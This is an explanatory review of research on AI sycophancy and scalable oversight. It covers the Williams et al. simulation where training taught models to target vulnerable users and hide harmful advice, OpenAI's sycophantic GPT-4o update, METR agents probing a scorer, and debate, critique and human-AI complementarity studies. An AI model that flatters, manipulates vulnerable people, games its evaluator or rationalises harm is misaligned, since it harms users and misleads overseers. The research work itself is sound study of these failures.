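| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 80.2% |

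Targeting the vulnerable users triples approval among them but raises average approval by only 1.2 points, so a developer who tracks the average would hardly notice. As long as the model can distinguish these users, training can reward it for treating them differently from everyone else. Paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

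Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total. The safety data did improve the model's results on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem anyway, and a model that had learned to target the vulnerable 2% scored the same as it had before training.

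They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York, which was subtler but earned approval for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini also measured much of the remaining harm, so the results may understate the kinds of harm it tends to miss.

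When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, the trained model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This makes the reasoning a poor warning sign, although it doesn't show that the model was consciously rationalising.

These results all come from simulated users, which is the main reason for caution. The researchers instructed the simulators to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so or how easily a model could recognise them. It does show that simple training on approval can teach a model to identify such people if they exist and leave recognisable signs. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether training would affect the much larger systems of 2026 as readily, given their more thorough safety training.

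Williams and colleagues argue that an experiment with real users would be expensive and raise ethical problems. They cite the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but the failed replication has weakened that support.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people could have used this version. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

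The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company had wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive, but hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The account says that OpenAI uses ratings from users to teach its models, but doesn't say what the company had changed about those ratings.

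OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gives more detail. The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

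The company presents this as an early assessment. It says that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It doesn't report results for a version of the model trained without the new signal, which would have shown how much of the change the ratings caused.

Several checks came before the release, and none of them stopped it:

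| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone |

Users approved of the model, but expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI went with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial with users measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it couldn't show whether the model was better or only more pleasing, even though it looked like independent evidence. The expert testers' judgement hadn't been part of the training, and it was the only check that hinted at the problem.

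The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback from the wider public therefore helped the company correct the problem within days, although feedback had probably also helped to cause it. The correction was quick in large part because the flattery was so obvious. If a model catered only to a small group, as in the simulated experiment, the problem might go unnoticed for much longer.

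In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between personalities. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

Some of these measures depend on users' approval more than others. Tests for sycophancy can detect it even in a model that people enjoy. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though people may rate bad advice more accurately once they have had time to regret it. Letting users choose a model's personality gives them more control over its manner, but someone who most needs to hear disagreement could choose a personality that never disagrees.

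The episode is useful evidence because nobody set it up to make an AI system cater to people. It involved a real product and a training signal that OpenAI had good commercial and practical reasons to use. The evidence is weaker in that everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI, which described it in general terms and gave no figures.

### Why people reward agreement

Training on approval favours sycophancy only if people approve of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people do approve of sycophancy, even when it makes the advice worse. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. A 2025 version of the paper, by Cheng and colleagues, describes two of these experiments, with 1,604 participants,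 in detail.

In the first of two studies, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had found the user to be in the wrong, then saw an AI response that either took the user's side or agreed with the judges. In the second, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up one version of this AI to be sycophantic and another not to be. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

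| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Written scenario | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Their personality, background and attitude to AI made little difference to the effect. One possible reason they became less willing to apologise is that the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

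The live conversations are a better guide to ordinary use than the written scenarios, and they had much smaller effects on judgement. The experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Still, random assignment makes it fairly clear that the sycophantic responses changed people's views and earned better ratings. Training on those ratings would favour sycophantic responses.

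Figures on how often models are sycophantic need more careful interpretation. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. A model that answered at random would also side with about half of them. Because the sample contained no posters who were in the right, we can't tell from this figure whether the models were biased towards the user or judged disputes poorly.

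Another test used 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. Among responses that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action, models endorsed it 47% of the time. A typical model gave about 1,430 such responses, so it explicitly approved in roughly one in ten of all its responses. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold with broader definitions that include implicit approval.

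These measurements can't show where the sycophancy came from either. Models learn to agree with people both from the human writing they are first trained on and from later training on feedback, and Williams and colleagues note that the share due to feedback remains unclear. Developers have released several generations of models since the 2025 version of the study, so its rates shouldn't be read as measurements of the systems people use in late 2026.

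### Real conversations and persuasive ability

Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated analysis to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her own values, or lead her to act against them. They call this potential for disempowerment. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life. In some, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them.

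Users also gave better ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. This extends Cheng and colleagues' finding to people using a product for their own purposes. But the study assessed the risk of harm from the text of conversations, not whether harm occurred. Users chose what to discuss and whether to leave a rating, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect who left ratings and what they discussed.

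In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An evaluator therefore can't assume she would resist a system whose training had favoured persuading her. But persuasion was the task these systems were given, so the finding doesn't show that training on approval leads systems to use this ability when nobody has asked them to.

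METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how its scorer worked.

Researchers could connect these findings by training current models of different persuasive ability on the approval of real evaluators. The models would get all the material they need to do the task and no instruction to persuade. If persuasive ability makes catering worse, evaluators should approve more of the wrong answers from the more persuasive models after training, even when those models are no less accurate.

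## Can assistance make people better overseers?

Assistance has made people better at judging AI systems' work in some experiments, but it has rarely made them clearly more accurate than the AI's own answers. It has helped most when it gave people evidence to check and left the verdict to them. When people also saw the AI's verdict, they were more likely to repeat its mistakes, which an overseer needs to catch.

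### How researchers test assistance

To test whether help makes people better judges, researchers need problems whose answers they know and their participants don't. The usual design, called sandwiching, uses a task that experts do well, a group of people who can't do it, and a model whose ability lies between the two. Researchers give the less expert group a protocol, a set of rules for what the model provides and how people use it, and measure how close the group comes to the experts. Many studies use an answer key in place of the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, trace sandwiching to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and its formal version to Bowman and colleagues (2022).

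An assistance protocol has to beat people's unaided judgement. It also has to beat deference to the model, because a person who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the model and provides no oversight.

A protocol can beat both the unaided person and the model alone even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person thinks she knows the answer to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, gets 95% of those right and guesses the rest. Unaided, she scores 63.5%. The model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If she answers the questions she thinks she knows and accepts the model's answers to the others, she scores 77.5% without having assessed any of its answers. If the model's accuracy improves to 98%, the same strategy scores 97.1%, slightly less than she would get by accepting all of the model's answers.

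Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Confirmation Bias* that this strategy produced part of the best-known sandwiching result. Bowman and colleagues had found that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the attempts at factual questions and found that people sent fewer messages when they got the answer right (4.5 on average) than when they got it wrong (5.6), and did best when they sent none. This fits people answering what they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. But people may also have asked more about harder questions, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern was absent for questions about long stories, which people had no time to read and so couldn't answer from their own knowledge.

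### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent can expose it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. They assigned each debater one of two possible answers to defend. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, having seen the earlier rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text. The judge then read the transcript of at most 900 words and chose an answer.

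For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant. The consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, and the judge didn't know which.

| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

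For the language-model judge, debate closed about 62% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. Human judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. Counting only the verdicts in which they were at least 75% confident, which covered 65% of the questions, raised their accuracy to 94%.

Human judges made different mistakes under the two protocols. When they got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. With a consultant, it was usually because the judge had failed to draw out the passages that would have exposed a wrong answer. A better debater would fix the first problem, but a better consultant could make the second worse by steering the judge away from those passages more effectively.

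Khan and colleagues checked this by generating several arguments at each turn and keeping the one a model rated most likely to persuade the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This matters for catering because selecting for approval had opposite effects depending on whether the model faced an opponent. But the researchers did not train models to win debates, which would exploit any weakness in the judge much more strongly.

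The judges were also missing only the text, and verified quotations showed them part of it. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, some with no hidden text, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the judge couldn't see a source text, debate also beat answering without help, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better when given the text than when given a debate. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate helped little or not at all.

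Consultancy matters because it resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a consultant. However, everyday assistants are right much more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by looking only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Their approval therefore gave almost no information about whether the answer was correct, and training on it would reinforce the consultant's errors. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

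Later evidence from human judges has been less encouraging. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions to discuss with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who discussed the questions with it scored 69%, and people who also read one-round arguments for both answers scored 73%, which is not distinguishable from the model's score. When Google DeepMind researchers showed fact-checkers opposing write-ups by the same assistant, they did no better than without help. The arguments in both studies were single exchanges rather than full debates, so the findings don't contradict Khan and colleagues' result. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight protocol beat human judges who only heard a frontier model argue for its own answer.

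Debate depends on truth having some advantage in an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured that advantage in conversations between a person and a single model. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial view. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when the person was already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a language model than when it was a human. An overseer who doesn't know the subject therefore can't count on noticing a false claim, which makes the opponent and the verified quotations in a debate more important.

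### Critique

A critic model lists the faults it finds in a piece of work instead of arguing for an answer, and a person checks them before giving a verdict. This can help even if the person could never have found the faults alone. For example, if the critic lists two customers paying at the same moment as a possible problem, the developer reviewing the online shop's repair can test that case.

OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring model mistake. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. They also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Because these ratings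 came from real training data, this is fairly direct evidence that assistance could improve feedback.

The critics' typical error was reporting bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors therefore helped by filtering the critic's claims rather than by finding more bugs, so the team would miss most of what the critic missed. The filtering is still useful because false alarms take time to investigate and could persuade a reviewer to reject good work.

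### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

People who can look things up might catch errors without relying on an AI to point them out. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into or from Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had written or reworded the questions so that searching the web for them would not turn up the answers.

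Participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they had been told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final probability. Half the participants, chosen at random, also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate to check its answer.

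The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit. Among the 67 participants in the first of two waves, the suggestions slightly reduced accuracy, but this did not recur in the second.

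Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. When people found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer, many took this as support for it. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing "specifically disputed" its answer.

In a single case this reasoning can be sound, because contradictions should turn up more often when an answer is wrong. Across many wrong answers, though, a person who weighs evidence accurately should lose confidence. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research finds a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Finding nothing should raise her confidence from 75% to 80%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 33%. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability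 p. In this example, average log odds across the wrong answers falls from 1.10 to 0.77:

0.7 × log(0.80 / 0.20) + 0.3 × log(0.33 / 0.67) ≈ 0.77

The average should never rise if people correctly judge how often each finding occurs. Participants' average did rise, so they must have found their research more reassuring than it was, or become more willing to defer for some other reason. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Some of the rise may have been delayed deference. One participant who could not make sense of a legal question relied on the fact that the AI was usually right.

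The poor quality of the suggestions probably contributed. Experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had written these suggestions for finding its own mistakes. The questions were also hard for lay people even with good directions, so expert judges might have done better.

The study also suggests a limit to a common remedy, which is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and the participants did it for every question. But a person whose guess is close to 50% has little reason to stick with it, so the remedy may work only for people who know enough to form a view.

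### Which cases to hand to people

If people judge some identifiable set of cases better than an AI does, a developer can send them those cases and let the AI judge the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful raters. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that matched the most common verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters.

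For the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed. The AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs on just these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, as a short calculation confirms:

gain = share handed over × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points

The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors and people don't get the same cases wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it did best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones. More importantly, only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in the low-confidence group. People never saw the other 125, and the method would miss any error that an AI makes with high confidence.

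The researchers then varied the help raters received, assigning a separate group of about 72 people to each of ten conditions. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, accuracy clearly improved only when raters saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, without its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy was about 73%, compared with 69% for unaided raters. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence scored 79%, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64%, compared with 61.5%, so seeing the evidence at least did not make them less accurate.

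Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even though the score was low for all these sentences and raters had been warned that the AI might be wrong.

In a further round, raters who saw the evidence judged the low-confidence sentences, and their majority verdict was right for 84.5% of them. Using those verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. That round took place later and was open to earlier participants, so practice may account for some of the improvement. By the last round, unaided raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Seeing the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's full output with its confidence did worse than those who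 had no help. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether their assistance still works as the people using it improve.

These findings fit the meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise important exceptions. Teams did better than either people or AI alone where people had been more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where it had been more accurate. They tended to do worse on decisions and better when creating content. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Jain and colleagues got a gain from combining people with an AI that was better overall, by finding cases where the AI was not better.

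Two follow-up projects show how hard that is to repeat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to knowledge, long documents and deception. Combining people's answers with GPT-5-mini's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to when to ask a person. On the questions where the model was least confident, seeing the two answers it rated most likely raised people's accuracy from 28% to 38%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

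The team also broke questions into parts and asked people to answer the parts where the model's confidence was low. This helped with looking up facts and reading long texts but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and answers that might be lies. Unaided groups of three were almost as accurate as Anthropic's model Sonnet and made different mistakes. Other groups saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. The published figures are enough to work out how the overlap between people and model changed:

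| Share of all items | Unaided people | People shown three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

With assistance, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of items on which people could have corrected the model fell by almost half. A perfect method for choosing between the person's verdict and the model's could have reached 78.0% accuracy with unaided people, but only 72.4% with assisted ones. The methods that Shi and colleagues tried fell far short of both figures. Even when the best method was picked for each of 260 set-ups, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the person or the model, whichever was better.

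Listing alternative answers was meant to help people notice when the model's top choice was wrong. In one dataset of possible lies, when the top choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one. The answers were listed in random order, which hid the model's preference, so people weren't just deferring to its ranking. The top choice may have convinced people for the same reasons the model ranked it first. People recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans with the list (81%) than without it (90%).

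The comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of assistance. On two of the eight datasets, the model giving advice had no search engine, while the version used to measure Sonnet's accuracy did. This may explain why advice cut people's accuracy at checking facts by 26 points. Whether assistance helps also depends heavily on the task. On one dataset about treating social groups fairly, it raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

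### When the system pulls further ahead

All these experiments used problems that somebody could already solve. To ask what happens with more capable systems, Recchia and colleagues suggest treating oversight as a game between an evaluator and a stronger, possibly deceptive model, a framing they take from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). The Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used to rate debaters shows how quickly such a game could become one-sided:

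probability that the evaluator wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Here the gap is the number of points by which the system's rating exceeds the evaluator's. The evaluator wins half the time when there is no gap, 24% of the time when the gap is 200 points, and 9% when it is 400.

The ratings measure skill at this game, which may not rise at the same rate as general ability. Suppose, for example, that every 100 points of progress in AI adds 100 points to a system's skill at hiding errors and 60 points to the evaluator's skill at finding them, because her assistant improves too. If their ratings start equal, she will win 24% of the time after 500 points of progress and 9% after 1,000. A protocol that gives her a fixed head start of 200 points only postpones the decline. To prevent it, the protocol has to help her more as systems improve.

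In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, stronger debaters gained more when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. Kenton and colleagues found a slight trend in the same direction when the judge couldn't see the source text, and no clear trend on other questions. Any projection also assumes that one number can summarise a player's skill, that trends among weaker systems continue among stronger ones, and that the game includes the tricks a real system might use.

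### Tasks without clear answers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. It argues that this research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers' approval of such work doesn't show that it is correct. Errors that reviewers miss survive training on approval, and agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, which reviewers wouldn't think to look for.

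Even if each result is sound, combining them is also difficult. Suppose a reviewer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all favour it. Each study was certain to do so if the system were safe, and had a 50% chance of doing so if it were unsafe. If the studies are independent, the probability that the system is unsafe falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them favourable whether or not the system is safe, the probability is 9%. A reviewer who correctly approves each study but overlooks the possibility of a shared flaw could therefore underestimate the probability that the system is unsafe by a factor of more than 90. The paper argues that debate and similar protocols have no satisfactory way to account for such flaws.

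One reply is that breaking a task down is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if the parts are still hard. The paper accepts this but leaves open how often the parts are easier. It recommends testing that by sandwiching again, both with research questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and with finished projects whose results the model has never seen. Such tests can rule out bad protocols, but a protocol that passes might still fail on questions that nobody can answer, where the experts' shared mistakes would go undetected.

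Jain and colleagues offer a different reply for questions of value. People's considered preferences define the right answer to what they want, so their judgement can't become obsolete in the way that human fact-checking might. Human input is therefore necessary, but not every approval is reliable, because people contradict themselves and their answers change with the wording of a question. The argument also doesn't apply to whether a system is deceiving its developers, which is a matter of fact.

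Another objection is that science has always depended on fallible judgement and has corrected its mistakes by testing ideas against the world. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiment and theory led them to abandon the idea. The paper argues that this kind of correction works only when people can survive their mistakes and learn from them. If the developer approves a faulty repair to the online shop, customers will complain and she can fix it. But if a company wrongly concludes that a highly capable system is safe and deploys it, the harm may be done before anyone finds the error.
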